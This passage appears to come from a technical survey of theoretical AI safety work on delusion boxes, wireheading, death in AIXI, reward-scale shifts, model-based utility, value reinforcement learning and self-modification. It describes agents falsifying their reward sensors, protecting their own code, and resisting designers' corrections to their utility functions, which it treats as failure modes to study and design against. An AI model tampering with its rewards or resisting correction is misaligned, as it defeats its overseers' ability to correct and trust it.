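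A real device might not need its agent to keep it running. A photograph taped over a camera stays there when the robot is switched off, so the third premise fails for one of the simplest delusion boxes. The robot might still protect its own code as a means of guarding the photograph, because its owner can take the photograph down and the robot may be the only one who would put it back. In Ring and Orseau's model, nobody else can reach the box, so a box with a memory would remove the agent's motive to protect its code.

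All of this assumes that the agent's history continues after deletion. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) instead models the probability of death as the amount by which the agent's predicted probabilities sum to less than one. Under this model, a box that gives reward after death adds nothing to the agent's expected reward.

### Finding somewhere safe

The goal-seeking agent cannot watch for danger as easily as the reinforcement learner, because it generally has to replace the informative part of its observations to fake its goal. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes. The agent may first look for a safe state in the inner environment and then use the box for as long as its goal requires. Or it may pursue the goal without the box, unless doing so would put it in danger. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment.

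The paper does not calculate how far the agent would go to find safety, but the answer follows from the agent's horizon function. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so a shelter one step away is worth the trip only if it at least doubles the chance of success. A shelter ten steps away would have to make success at least 1,024 times as likely.

Suppose the robot's goal is to see 100 clean pictures in a row, and that it fakes them with the box. At a risk of 1 percent per step, it has about a 37 percent chance of staying intact long enough to send the last program. In a shelter where the risk is 0.1 percent, its chance is about 91 percent, roughly two and a half times as high, so the robot would go to the shelter if it were one step away but not two. If the goal needed only three pictures, the robot would hardly ever go.

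The goal-seeker also loses interest in survival once it has reached its goal, because nothing afterwards has any value to it. Ring and Orseau write that goal-seeking agents also come to resemble survival agents. This seems too strong for the agent they defined, which has a reason to protect itself only until it reaches its goal. A designer could write a goal that took a very long time to satisfy, but the halving would make such a goal worth almost nothing to the agent from the start.

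### The prediction-seeker's dilemma

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton, which makes the box pass on whatever the inner environment sends. An intact agent can produce predictable observations without limit. If it becomes this simpleton, its observations come straight from a complicated world, and it makes many prediction errors for a long time. The optimal prediction-seeker therefore tries to keep its code intact and behaves much like the survival agent.

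The result depends on what the simpleton does with the box. The simpleton from Statement 6 makes the box output 0 at every step. This is the worst possible outcome for a reinforcement learner, but a prediction-seeker would have no reason to avoid becoming that simpleton, because a constant signal is about as predictable as a signal can be. Neither argument therefore establishes that the kind of agent it covers will resist modification in general.

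The learning prediction-seeker needs information about the world to live longer, but gathering it may be dangerous, and any new information also causes prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this the agent's "cruel dilemma" and think the agent will probably find the box quite appealing.

The dilemma does not always lead the robot to watch only blank pictures. Suppose it predicts real pictures correctly half the time and blank ones always, and that deletion turns it into the simpleton that passes on real pictures. If it watches only blank pictures, it cannot see threats, and its risk of deletion is 1 percent per step. Over 100 steps it expects about 63 correct predictions before deletion and 18 after, for a total of about 82. If it looks at the room from time to time, it can keep the risk down to 0.1 percent per step, but it loses half a correct prediction per look on average.

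Looking once every ten steps gives an expected total of about 93, so the robot should look. Looking every second step gives about 74, which is worse than never looking. The break-even point is about one look in three. A prediction-seeker in a world with slow and visible dangers would therefore look regularly, while one that needed constant vigilance to survive would do better never to look and to accept the risk. The reinforcement learner doesn't face this choice, because it can read the true information and the false reward in the same observation.

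### Why the knowledge-seeker takes risks

The delusion box cannot give a knowledge-seeking agent unlimited knowledge, but the agent still needs its code because a simpleton would not choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the agent "somewhat more timorous", but claim in their Statement 7 that the optimal knowledge-seeker cannot be reduced to a survival agent.

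They argue for this with a simpler relative, a surprise-seeking agent whose utility is 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. For this agent to be a survival agent, surprise and intact code would have to go together at every step. They assume that a modified agent receives a constant, predictable input of 0, so surprise does require intact code. But intact code does not guarantee surprise, because an intelligent agent can sit in a dull room. (The two implication arrows in the paper are the wrong way round, but the explanation in words is clear.)

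The argument shows that the two utility functions differ, but agents with different utility functions may still choose the same actions in a particular world. An example shows how these two agents can act differently. Suppose an agent can stay in a sealed cupboard, where it is perfectly safe and has nothing to learn, or go into a workshop, where each step halves the remaining weight of its hypotheses and carries a small risk of deletion. The survival agent stays in the cupboard, while the knowledge-seeker goes into the workshop. The knowledge-seeker would go even if it were certain to be deleted after its first observation, because that observation would still halve the remaining weight.

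The knowledge-seeker does become more careful when it has a better alternative. In a library, for example, the agent would be safe but could halve the weight only at every second step, so 1/32 of the weight, or about 3.1 percent, would be left after ten steps. In the workshop, an agent that survived all ten steps would be left with about 0.1 percent, but an agent deleted early would be left with much more. If the risk of deletion in the workshop is 1 percent per step, the expected remainder there is about 1.1 percent, so the agent chooses the workshop. If the risk is 10 percent, the expected remainder is about 9.1 percent, so it chooses the library.

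## Death in AIXI and the effect of the reward scale

AIXI's definition allows a history to stop altogether, whereas in Ring and Orseau's model a replacement program carries it on. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter interpret such a stop as the agent's death. They show that whether the agent avoids or seeks death depends on where zero lies on the reward scale.

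### Programs that fall silent

Suppose that half of the weight remaining after a history h belongs to programs that would answer action a with a light picture, and 30 percent to programs that would answer with a dark one. The other 20 percent belongs to programs that would run forever without producing another output. The probabilities of the two pictures then sum to only 0.8, and the shortfall is

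L(ha) = 1 − Σₒ ρ(o | ha) = 0.2

A probability assignment whose total can be less than 1 in this way is called a semimeasure, and the shortfall is called the semimeasure loss. Designers cannot filter out the silent programs, for the same reason that AIXI is not computable.

An agent chooses each action based on a history that ends in an observation. If the next observation never comes, the agent cannot act again, and Martin and colleagues consider it natural to call this a kind of death. The definition is very general, because for any sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure that represents it.

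A more familiar way to model death is a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same observation and reward forever. If that reward is 0, every policy has the same value in both models. This is because the missing 0.2 can be assigned to an extra observation that means "dead", whose reward of 0 adds nothing to the agent's expected total, just as the missing probability added nothing. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a value of 0, although its definition doesn't assign death a value.

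This equivalence holds if the agent gets credit for all the rewards it receives before the stop, as it does in the value recursion. An older definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and then zero reward forever. Under the older definition, the agent takes the 0.01 because the reward of 1 doesn't count. Such an agent would give up almost any reward to keep its history going. Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive definition, mainly because it makes a nearly optimal agent easier to approximate.

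### Moving the zero

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its true environment, assuming that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The proofs use the fact that certain death has value 0, which is less than any positive value and more than any negative one. The first theorem still allows an agent with positive rewards to risk death for a large enough gain.

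Adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's choices when death is possible, because a dead agent receives no reward to add the constant to. Normally, the constant changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so it makes no difference. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 0.5 per step, counts the next ten steps equally, and has a switch that is certain to end its history at once. The table shows what happens as the reward scale shifts from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. In the last column, pressing the switch leads instead to an explicit death state that always gives the lowest reward on the scale.

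| Reward scale | Cleaning for ten steps | Switch that ends the history | Switch that leads to a death state |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| [−0.25, 0.75] | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| [−1, 0] | −5 | 0 | −10 |

The robot cleans on the original scale but presses the switch on [−1, 0], even though the differences in reward between states of the floor are the same. It is indifferent between the two actions on [−0.5, 0.5]. With an explicit death state, shifting the rewards has no effect, since the value of cleaning always exceeds that of pressing the switch by 5. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number wouldn't change the robot's choice either, because a reward of 0 would still be 0.

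The same effect occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the standard practice of setting the value after termination to zero, as if zero meant "no information". This makes ending a task look too bad if the rewards are positive and too good if they are negative. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two that detect this bias. In both, the agent can end the episode early or keep moving between two states. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased toward ending episodes does well on the second task and badly on the first.

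The value assigned to death matters in other theories of action too. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) studies an agent that must maintain its energy and scores possible futures by a penalty. If death carries no penalty, under some settings the agent ranks a nearly dead state above a well-fed one and is rewarded for starving. When the penalty for death is 100, the agent both survives and explores.

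### A box worth no more than death

Neither Ring and Orseau nor Martin and colleagues combine a delusion box with a shifted reward scale, so the consequences below are inferences from their two models.

On the scale [0, 1], ten steps with the box are worth 10 to the robot, ten steps of cleaning are worth 5 and death is worth 0, so the robot uses the box and avoids death. On [−1, 0], the box delivers a reward of at most 0, so ten steps with it are worth 0, the same as death. The robot still prefers the box to cleaning, which is worth −5, but it is indifferent between the box and death, and its tie-breaking rule decides. The second theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires every reward to be negative. Martin and colleagues summarise the theorem as applying to [−1, 0], which is slightly too broad, since an agent that can secure a reward of 0 forever gains nothing by dying.

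The tie also requires the robot to be certain that the box exists. If it assigns a 1 percent probability to the box not existing, trying the box is worth about −0.05, because a failed attempt sends it back to cleaning. A switch that is certain to end the history is worth exactly 0, so the robot presses the switch.

This affects the equivalence between a reinforcement learner with the box and a survival agent, which assumes that the simpleton gets a reward of 0, the lowest on the scale. If a shift to [−1, 0] lowers the simpleton's reward to −1, like every other reward, the agent still loses by being replaced and the equivalence holds. If the simpleton still makes the box output 0, it now gets the highest possible reward, so the agent loses nothing by being replaced. The agent also loses nothing if deletion ends the history. Whether an agent with the box protects itself therefore depends on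 both the box and the value its designers give to being switched off.

Designers could not make an agent prefer death to the box, but still prefer work to death, by shifting the rewards. Honest work earns less than the box on every scale, so any shift that makes the box worse than death makes work worse than death too. A shift can easily make work worse than death while the box remains better than death. On the scale [−0.9, 0.1], ten steps with the box are worth 1 and ten steps of cleaning are worth −4, so the robot with the box protects itself, while the honest robot looks for the switch.

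The same problem limits a safety measure that Martin and colleagues tentatively propose. An agent with negative rewards seeks death, so it would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. They call this a tripwire. Its advantage is that nobody has to define or enforce a forbidden condition. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. The agent would also be useful only while it was unable to destroy itself.

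### Why survivors feel safe

AIXI does not know its true environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death. It can never observe its own death, so its experience can only lower that estimate. Suppose the robot considers two worlds equally probable. In the dangerous one, its history has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step, or 0.1 percent if it spends the step guarding itself. The safe world is the same except that the history never ends. Each step the robot survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.99 if the robot was unguarded and by 0.999 if it was guarded.

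The robot gives the dangerous world a probability of about 5 percent after 300 unguarded steps, but still about 43 percent after 300 guarded steps. The reckless robot therefore ends up more confident than the careful one that it is not in the dangerous world. This happens even if both robots are in that world, where only about one reckless robot in twenty would survive 300 steps.

Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero as it survives, whatever the true chance is. In their proof, every environment with a risk of death has a safe counterpart that redistributes the probability of death among the possible observations. As long as the agent lives, the odds of the true environment against this counterpart never rise, and they fall whenever the agent survives a real risk.

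This applies only to the actions AIXI takes. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its observations would be the same whether or not the cliff is deadly. It therefore goes on believing that the cliff may be deadly, even if it becomes sure that it will live forever.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program can get stuck in a calculation while the robot it describes is undamaged. And if someone smashed the robot's camera, a program could describe the result as an endless series of black pictures, with no semimeasure loss.

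They propose that the missing 0.2 in the first example could just mean that a fifth of the weight is not assigned to any prediction: the history will continue, but the agent doesn't know how. The true probability of a light picture could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and that of a dark one anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Imprecise probability theorists call this set of candidate distributions a credal set. It contains every proper probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

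The agent also needs a rule for choosing when its probabilities are imprecise. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. For bounded utilities, it equals the lowest expected utility over the distributions in the credal set. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case. Suppose a light picture is worth 1 and a dark one 0.4. In the worst case, the missing fifth of the probability goes to dark, and the action is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the missing fifth is instead read as death, it is worth 0, and the action is worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62.

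The two readings agree exactly if no reward is negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, because the worst future then gives a reward of 0 at every step, as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for discounted sums of rewards and describe the agreement as almost coincidental.

If 0 is not a possible reward, the readings can recommend opposite actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is an even chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and, on the death reading, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of action 2 is higher but do not give the figure. It follows from the worst future after a stop, which is now a reward of 1 at every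 step. If W is the value of always choosing action 2, then

W = ½ · (1 + ½W) + ½ · 1

so W = 4/3. An agent that reads the missing probability as death plays safe, while one that reads it as ignorance chooses the perilous action every time.

### AIXI with other utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI beyond rewards. A utility function assigns a value to every history, including histories that stop, and the agent is the policy with the highest expected utility under AIXI's usual prior. Designers could then choose the value of a stop directly instead of accepting the 0 that the reward scale gives it. The framework also covers the knowledge-seeking agents. Wyeth and Hutter say Orseau hinted at a general class of utility-based agents but did not develop it rigorously.

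The utility function has to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines the utility of the whole history to any desired accuracy. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent receives a reward only the first time it presses a button, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

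If the utility function is continuous, an optimal policy exists. If a computer can also approximate the utility function from below, with underestimates that converge on the true value, it can approximate the worst-case value of the best policy in the same way. Under the death reading, this kind of approximation generally fails once negative rewards are possible. The ignorance reading is therefore mathematically convenient, but that convenience is not evidence that silent programs represent ignorance.

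The new utility functions still take only the agent's history as input, so they do not remove the delusion box. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), an earlier proposal that Wyeth and Hutter cite, made the same objection to AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs and says any application to safety would come much later.

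### What the robot would protect

A third option is Solomonoff's normalisation, which ignores the programs that make no prediction and scales up the probabilities from the others until they sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophically justified version of it.

Suppose the robot can clean for ten steps at 0.5 per step, or go through a door and earn 0.6 per step. If it goes through the door, programs with a fifth of the total weight immediately stop producing percepts. Cleaning is worth 5 on the scale [0, 1] and −5 on [−1, 0]. The table gives the value of going through the door.

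| Treatment of the silent fifth | Door on [0, 1] | Door on [−1, 0] | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 4.8 | −3.2 | Stays on the first scale, goes on the second |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 4.8 | −5.2 | Stays on both |
| Normalisation | 6 | −4 | Goes on both |

The choice depends on the scale only under the death reading. Under the other two, every possible history runs for all ten steps, so a shift changes every total by the same amount. The ignorance reading also removes the indifference between the box and death. On [−1, 0], the box is worth 0 over ten steps, while complete silence counts as ten rewards of −1. The robot would therefore avoid silence on any scale, and it would lose more reward from silence if it had a working box.

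But on this reading the robot avoids situations that its programs cannot predict, which may not be the ones that would destroy it. If all its programs could fully describe a fatal accident, it would judge the accident by the rewards they predicted afterwards and would have no special reason to avoid it. With normalisation, silent programs give it no reason for caution. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) therefore requires anyone who extends AIXI to specify how the agent treats missing probability. One option is to add an explicit observation for termination, but this changes the formal environment, so theorists would have to check that the assumptions behind their results still hold.

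## Utility functions about the world instead of the observations

Reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the delusion box because their utility depends only on what they observe. In 2012 Hibbard proposed changing that premise. His agent first uses its history to infer a model of the world, and then computes its utility from the state of the world in that model. If q is the model and z is one possible sequence of hidden states in it, the utility of a history is

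u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The agent assigns a utility to every course of events that the model allows and averages these utilities, weighted by probability. Suppose a cleaning robot has taped a photograph of a clean floor over its lens. Its history contains the image of a clean floor, but also the action of taping up the photograph. Under a reasonable model, the photograph explains the image, so the image doesn't make a clean floor more probable.

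This utility is still a function of the agent's history, so a history can be enough to keep an agent from deluding itself, as long as the utility function uses the agent's actions to interpret its observations. The utility of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent depends only on its observations. Hibbard notes that if the utility ignored actions, the agent could not account for having blinded itself.

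### Guessing a variable the agent cannot see

Hibbard's first example is a world with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. They change according to fixed rules, except for an occasional random flip:

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, otherwise the opposite value

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

The expression "r xor v" is true if exactly one of r and v is true. Each value moves from s to r to v, and the rule for s produces a new value. Without flips, the three variables either cycle through seven combinations or all stay false.

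The agent observes s and v but not r. At each step it guesses r, and its utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. It also has a simple delusion box. If it sets an action variable b to true, its two observations take values it has chosen.

Before it pursues this goal, the agent is trained with a different utility function that rewards it for learning about the world. During training it can discover that its observations follow a cycle of seven, which two true-or-false variables cannot produce. It can also switch the box on for a few steps and see that the cycle usually resumes at the right place afterwards, so the cycle must have continued outside its observations. Hibbard concludes that the agent will very probably learn the correct rules, because no other equally short set of rules fits. He supports this with a computer search through 1,458 candidates, in which only the true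 rules matched. He presents the conclusion as an argument rather than a proof, since the random flips could by coincidence suggest a wrong rule.

Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model leaves the box off. The expected utility of a guess is the probability that r has the guessed value, so the agent tries to maximize that probability. It needs true observations to do so, because any step it doesn't observe may contain a flip. Its model predicts that switching on the box would make its later guesses worse, with no gain in utility to compensate.

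Hibbard does not calculate the size of the loss, but it follows from his rules. With the box off, the agent has always seen s one step before the same value appears in r, so every guess is correct. If it switches the box on and leaves it on, its guess in the first step is still certain to be right, because it relies on an earlier observation. The chance of a correct guess is then 99 percent in the second step, about 96 percent in the eighth and about 72 percent in the 71st, and it eventually approaches 50 percent.

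An agent that uses the box for a single step loses only 0.01, and the loss comes one step later. An agent that counted only the present step would therefore be indifferent to the box. Even this small loss is enough to deter any agent that looks further ahead, because the agent gains nothing from the box.

In Hibbard's second example, the agent can observe the variable that its utility depends on. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent has to guess each value one step ahead, so it is certain to be right three times out of four and has an even chance the fourth time. Its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The table compares this agent with one whose utility depends on its observation, a variant that Hibbard does not discuss.

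| The agent's utility is 1 when its guess matches | Average with the box off | Average with the box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The variable in the world | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Its own observation | 0.875 | 1 |

The two agents behave the same way and score the same when the box is off. When it is on, an agent whose utility comes from matching its guess to its observation makes the box show whatever it guessed.

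### What the designer has to know

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his approach with examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. A more general argument also supports the approach. An agent can always ignore information it has no use for, so if its utility depends only on the inner environment, a delusion box that discards information can at best leave it equally well off.

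Hibbard points out that a tie can occur in a deterministic world. If the random flips in his first example never happened, the agent could calculate r forever once it knew the rules, so it would lose nothing by switching on the box. This failure is mild because the agent would still guess r correctly with the box on. It would be serious if the agent's model were slightly wrong, because the agent would no longer see the observations that could correct the model.

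The harder limit is that the designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot refer to the variable r by name. Hibbard's designers instead describe r as the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe, and the agent looks for a match in its finished model. If the model had no unobserved variable, or had two, no variable would uniquely fit the description, and the agent would have to give up or keep learning in the hope of finding one that did.

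How much of a problem this is depends on what the designers know about the world:

- If they know it completely, as in chess, they can program the model and the utility function together.
- If they know some things about it, as with the physical world, they can describe people, buildings or pollution levels in words and pictures and let the agent find them in its model.
- If they know nothing about it, they cannot write a model-based utility function at all.

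Hibbard thinks that ignorance of this last kind would defeat any utility function. Designers of reinforcement learners also rely on what he considers significant knowledge about the world, because they assume that the reward accurately indicates what the agent should do. That is fair, but an agent whose utility function contains a description that matches nothing has no goal, while a reinforcement learner whose reward stops being accurate still has a goal, which it can satisfy with the box.

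### The reward as a target and as evidence

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter state the contrast between the two designs in two formulas. The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s, and receives one reward r. B stands for the agent's beliefs about which state will follow and which reward it will see there. A reinforcement learner values the action at

V_RL(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

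while a utility agent, which has a utility function u over states, values it at

V_u(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

The utility agent's formula does not include the observed reward, so falsifying the reward does not increase the agent's expected utility. Suppose a chess program wins 60 percent of its games and loses the rest, and a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Playing honestly is worth 0.2 to both a reinforcement learner and a utility agent. Losing on purpose while setting the reward sensor to 1 is worth 1 to the reinforcement learner and −1 to the utility agent.

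An agent whose utility function is defined over states of the world can still have an incentive to delude itself, because its sensors are part of that state. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that assigns to each state the reward the agent would observe in it. A utility agent with this function behaves like a reinforcement learner and falsifies its reward. Their guarantee therefore requires a utility function that depends only on the inner state, which is everything except the condition of the delusion function. If the utility also depends slightly on the delusion function, so that a delusion can change it by at most ε, this dependence changes the value of any action by at most ε.

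Designers also have to write u by hand, in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world. For a goal such as making people happy, that would be hard in any language. If the representation is a neural network that nobody can read, it may be hopeless. Reinforcement learning is popular because it spares designers this work. They only have to give rewards when they are satisfied.

Value reinforcement learning tries to combine the two. The agent assumes that there is a true utility function, which it doesn't know, and treats the reward as evidence about it. It starts with a prior C(u) over possible utility functions. When it receives reward r in state s, it discards every function that would have given s a different utility, much as a universal agent discards programs that made a wrong prediction. The value of an action is

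V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

This change alone leaves the formula equivalent to the reinforcement learner's. Every utility function consistent with a reward of r gives the state a utility of exactly r, so the average over those functions is also r.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the result with two utility functions for chess. The correct function, u₁, assigns −1 to a loss, while the wrong one, u₂, assigns 1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent considers u₁ twice as probable as u₂. If it loses and sets its reward to 1, only u₂ fits the evidence, and under u₂ losing is an excellent outcome. The agent has manipulated its evidence to support a goal that is easier to satisfy.

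Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection* why learning values invites this kind of manipulation but learning facts does not. An agent learning new values already has values, which affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to interfere with the process.

### Actions that keep the evidence honest

To prevent the manipulation, Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may take. The prior C implies a probability C(r | s) that the true utility of state s is r. An action is "consistency preserving" if

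B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. In other words, the reward that the agent expects to see must be exactly as uncertain as its opinion about what the state is worth.

In the chess example, the agent assigns a probability of 1/3 to a loss being worth 1. If it loses honestly, it expects a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, so the action passes. If it fixes the sensor at 1, it expects that reward with certainty, so the action fails. The agent can recognise tampering because it makes the reward too certain, so it doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. The table gives the value of three actions to four agents.

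| Agent | Neutral position, honest reward | Loss, honest reward | Loss, reward fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | 0 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Utility agent with the correct function u₁ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Value reinforcement learner without the restriction | 0 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Value reinforcement learner with the restriction | 0 | −1/3 | Not allowed |

Theorem 14 of the paper is that for an agent limited to consistency-preserving actions, the value of an action becomes

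V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward has dropped out, as it does for a utility agent, because the agent's updated belief in each utility function, averaged over the rewards it expects, equals its prior belief. No allowed action can therefore shift its beliefs in a direction it could have predicted, though the reward that actually arrives can still change them. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where you should learn that there is milk from seeing it, not from deciding to look.

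Without the restriction, the agent is a reinforcement learner, so the protection against wireheading comes entirely from the list of allowed actions, not from the agent's values. Everitt and Hutter chose a condition that a programmer can check by querying the agent's beliefs, even if nobody can tell from those beliefs whether a sensor is intact.

The condition still allows some delusions. In the neutral position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the agent may use a program that turns every reward into 0, or one that swaps 1 and −1. Everitt and Hutter's definition rules these programs out after a loss, because swapping the rewards would raise the probability of a 1 from 1/3 to 2/3, although they write as if the programs were still allowed. The allowed programs don't benefit the agent, and Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent tampers with its sensors only when it has a reason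 to. Their theorem does not cover accidents or other people tampering with the agent.

In the 20-state simulation where the reinforcement learner always falsified its reward, the value reinforcement learner with the restriction had seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions. So that it could work out its prior over these functions, Everitt and Hutter gave it two states where they knew the reward was honest. Each state yields seven equations, one per reward, and these were enough to recover the probabilities of all ten functions to high precision. Under most settings, the restriction then allowed the agent to choose only states with an honest reward.

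This agent, too, knew from the start what each delusion function did, so the experiment tests the condition, not whether a learning agent could apply it. The experiment also depended on a finite list of utility functions that included the true one.

### Where the prior comes from

The theorem requires B and C to agree in every state where the reward is accurate. Specifying such a prior for a realistic agent is an open problem, and Everitt and Hutter consider two approaches.

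One way to choose the prior is to derive it from the agent's beliefs about rewards, as in the simulation. The designers need some situations in which they are sure that nobody has tampered with the reward, and they need more of them as the number of candidate utility functions grows. They might arrange these situations by supervising the agent while it runs. Nobody knows how well the method works if there are infinitely many candidates, or if no prior exactly matches the agent's beliefs.

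The other option is to start with the prior and derive the beliefs about rewards from it. The two then agree automatically, but the designers have to describe how every possible form of tampering affects the reward. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most cases. They also note that designers who could do it would hardly need the rest of the method, since they could have the agent maximise the true reward directly.

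The candidate utility function that equates utility with observed reward fits every reward the agent could receive, including rewards produced by tampering, so no evidence can eliminate it. If the prior gives this function much weight, the agent has a reason to tamper even though its actions preserve consistency. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its weight may be too small to matter, but they do not show this.

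The theorem also covers only a single action and a single reward. Over many steps, an agent that learns about its utility function will have a somewhat different goal tomorrow than it has today. If it judges tomorrow's actions by today's goal, it may prefer not to learn. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to its owner, who may be at home or at work. The drone can find out which by giving up a little utility. Its present utility function is indifferent between the two places, so if it uses that function to decide, it will treat finding out as a waste. To deliver the sandwich properly, it has to decide using the utility function it will have once it knows where its owner is.

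### Judging a change of goal

The drone does better if it judges the future by its later goal, but for an agent that can choose its later goal this is dangerous. In the companion paper on self-modification, Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter compare three kinds of agents that can replace their own utility function or policy at any step. All three value an action at

E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′)]

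where h′ is the history after the next observation and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. They differ in which utility function they use for u and in whose actions they assume when they calculate V.

A hedonistic agent judges a change to itself by the utility function it will have afterwards. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its modified successor would do. Ring and Orseau's value recursion for agents with rewritable code is realistic in this sense.

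As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chess program averages a utility of 0.5 per step, and γ is 0.9. The bug described in the paper lets the program replace its utility function with one that gives every history a utility of 1. Every move would then have the same utility under the new function, and the program would average only 0.1 per step under the original one.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
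|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

Replacing the goal is worth 1.4 by the original standard, whichever agent does it, with 0.5 from the current step and 0.9 from all later steps. Only the realistic agent calculates this value correctly.

The paper proves a theorem for each agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the utility function that is always 1 is optimal after every history, because this gives the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have the same value, so an optimal ignorant agent may modify itself at any time or never, and might even damage its own circuits. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in all situations that actually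 arise.

Hibbard had proved a related result in 2012, but he assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. According to Everitt and his co-authors, Hibbard showed that an optimal agent can leave itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers every optimal realistic agent, however it breaks ties. They concede that a realistic agent performs well almost by definition, since it maximises the same quantity they use to measure performance. The theorem is more useful as a warning about the other two designs, especially the ignorant one, which designers get by default if they treat the agent as separate from its world.

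The guarantee assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on whether it has modified itself. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment rewards the agent for modifying itself, and a realistic agent may still accept such an offer.

The theorem also does not protect the agent's observations. According to a footnote in the paper, the chess program might leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard software so that it reports victories. A realistic reinforcement learner would therefore keep its goal of maximising reward and use the delusion box to pursue it. To avoid both failures, designers need to give the agent a utility function about the world and a realistic way of evaluating changes to that function.

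### The cost of a stable goal

An agent that protects its utility function also protects any mistakes in it. Everitt and his co-authors list three resulting problems. If the designers notice an error and try to correct the utility function, the agent will resist. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function, it may modify itself to stop learning. If the designers have added exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, the agent may remove it, because exploring more than seems worthwhile lowers expected utility.

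Value reinforcement learning is meant to avoid the second problem by evaluating actions according to the opinion the agent will have after seeing the reward. The restriction on actions then has to prevent the agent from choosing that opinion. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also supports leaving goals open, proving that, under certain conditions, an agent does better by refining its values before it acts than by treating them as settled. That argument applies to an agent that regards its utility function as provisional, but a realistic agent with a fixed utility function would see no gain in refining it.

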